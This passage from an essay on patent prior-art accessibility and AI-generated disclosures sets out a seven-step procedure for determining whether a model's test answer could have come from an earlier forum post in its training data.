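Patent law asks only the "could have" question, since earlier public material, called prior art, blocks a patent even if the inventor had never seen it. In the United States, a document counts if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it by "exercising reasonable diligence", as USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. (USPTO is the US patent office.)

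In two appeals, whether a document on a website counted as public depended on whether people could find it. In *Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions* (2012), the court accepted an article from an online forum about computer risks because people in the field knew the forum and could search it. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), the court did not count a technical report as public, although it had been on a university's website before the relevant date, because visitors could browse the reports only by author or year and the site's search function was unreliable.

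The October forum post would probably pass this test if the forum is well known among mathematicians and has a working search. But the test is for human readers. A crawler follows links regardless of subject, so it could have collected the technical report that people couldn't find. A model could therefore also have learned from documents that a patent court wouldn't call public.

The USPTO noted that people can use AI to create vast numbers of disclosures that nobody has reviewed, while the law presumes that a skilled person knows all the relevant prior art. It asked at what point the volume of these disclosures would make real documents too hard to find or become an undue barrier to patents, and whether machine-written disclosures should count as prior art at all.

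This is a practical problem because the burden of proof falls on the applicant. If an earlier document describes every part of an invention, the patent office presumes that the described device works unless the applicant shows otherwise. The presumption applies whether a person or a machine wrote the document. Somebody could cheaply publish a million generated descriptions, and an applicant might have to pay an expert to show that just one of them was nonsense.

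The USPTO's document was a request for comments and changed no rules. In reply, the Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO, 2024) argued that existing law was the right framework but that examiners needed guidance on public accessibility and on when to presume that a device works. That seems reasonable for genuine documents, since masses of unread pages may fail the accessibility test. But such guidance wouldn't help against backdated documents unless examiners also demanded independent evidence of the date.

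European Patent Office examiners use AI to search for prior art, and the office checks the results against its own document collections, according to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*. This should catch references that the AI invented, but it doesn't settle how examiners should treat a machine-written document that someone has published.

### Who pays for missing records

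| Dispute | Who has to prove what | Standard of proof | Who usually loses if records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical discovery | No formal rule, though mathematicians expect whoever announces a result to look for earlier work | Experts' judgement | The earlier author, who gets no credit |
| US copyright lawsuit | The owner has to prove copying | More likely than not | The owner |
| US patent application | The examiner has to produce a prior document, and the applicant has to rebut the presumption that it works | More likely than not | The public, which may get a patent on something old |
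| US patent lawsuit | The challenger has to prove that the document was public in time | Clear and convincing evidence | The challenger |

The same snapshot can therefore be enough for an examiner but too weak to overturn a patent in court. Courts can also hold missing records against a company. If it destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent after it should have expected a lawsuit, a US judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. This rule doesn't cover records the company never made, so it gives developers no reason to log more about training, and a developer that logs little may leave copyright owners with nothing to find.

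Whoever makes a scientific claim about a model should bear the burden of proof. The research group should have to support its claim that the model worked out the answer, and the critic should have to support the October date. If neither can, the test score remains unexplained, and the critic's failure doesn't prove the group right.

### A procedure for the March question

The group and the critic could settle most of their dispute in seven steps. They should agree on the first step before anyone starts searching, so that neither side can change the question to suit the evidence.

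1. **Fix the exact text.** The group saves and hashes the question, its answer, the prompt and the model's full output. The critic does the same with the forum page. They also agree on what would count as an earlier version: the same answer, a paraphrase, or a worked example with other numbers.

2. **Bracket the dates.** The group produces its timestamp from 12 March 2026 and, if it built the question from a beacon value, that value too. For the forum post, the critic needs an outside copy from before the cutoff. A Wayback Machine snapshot from 20 October would do, if the archive captured the file with the replies that day.

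3. **Search for earlier variants.** The searchers should look in other languages, old competitions and papers that use different terms, and keep a list of what they tried. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, shows why a single search is not enough. When its compilers reviewed an earlier version, they had to remove one problem because its answer was already in the literature. Variants found only on undated pages, or with dates that one person could have forged, should go on a separate list.

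4. **Establish the cutoff.** The developer states when it stopped collecting data for every stage of training, including the last. The group then checks that date with questions about later events, all of them published.

5. **Exclude look-up.** The group checks the log of the original test for searches and opened files. It repeats the test without internet access, using the same version of the model. If the original log is missing, a correct answer in the repeat shows that the model doesn't need to search, but not that it didn't search the first time.

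6. **Test the model and its data.** The group gives the model the opening words of the forum post and sees whether it continues them exactly. It also tries new versions of the question with different numbers. If the model solves nine out of ten, it can clearly do more than repeat one answer, although it may have learned the method from the post. If the developer agrees, an auditor searches the training data for the post and its variants, and confirms that the files match any hash published before training.

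7. **State what remains unknown.** The result should say separately whether the answer was public before the cutoff and whether the model learned it.

Suppose the October snapshot holds up under scrutiny, the cutoff seems right, and the model solves nine of the ten new versions but can't continue the post. The group then has to withdraw its argument that the model could not have seen the answer. It can still report that the model solves questions of this type without looking anything up. The critic can report that the answer was available for training, but not that the model learned it. Unless an auditor finds the post in the training data, nobody will know whether it contributed to the answer.

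If the critic can't find an independent copy from before the cutoff, the only support for the October date is the forum's own record. The objection doesn't defeat the group's argument, but the argument still depends on the developer's cutoff and on a search that may have missed an earlier solution.
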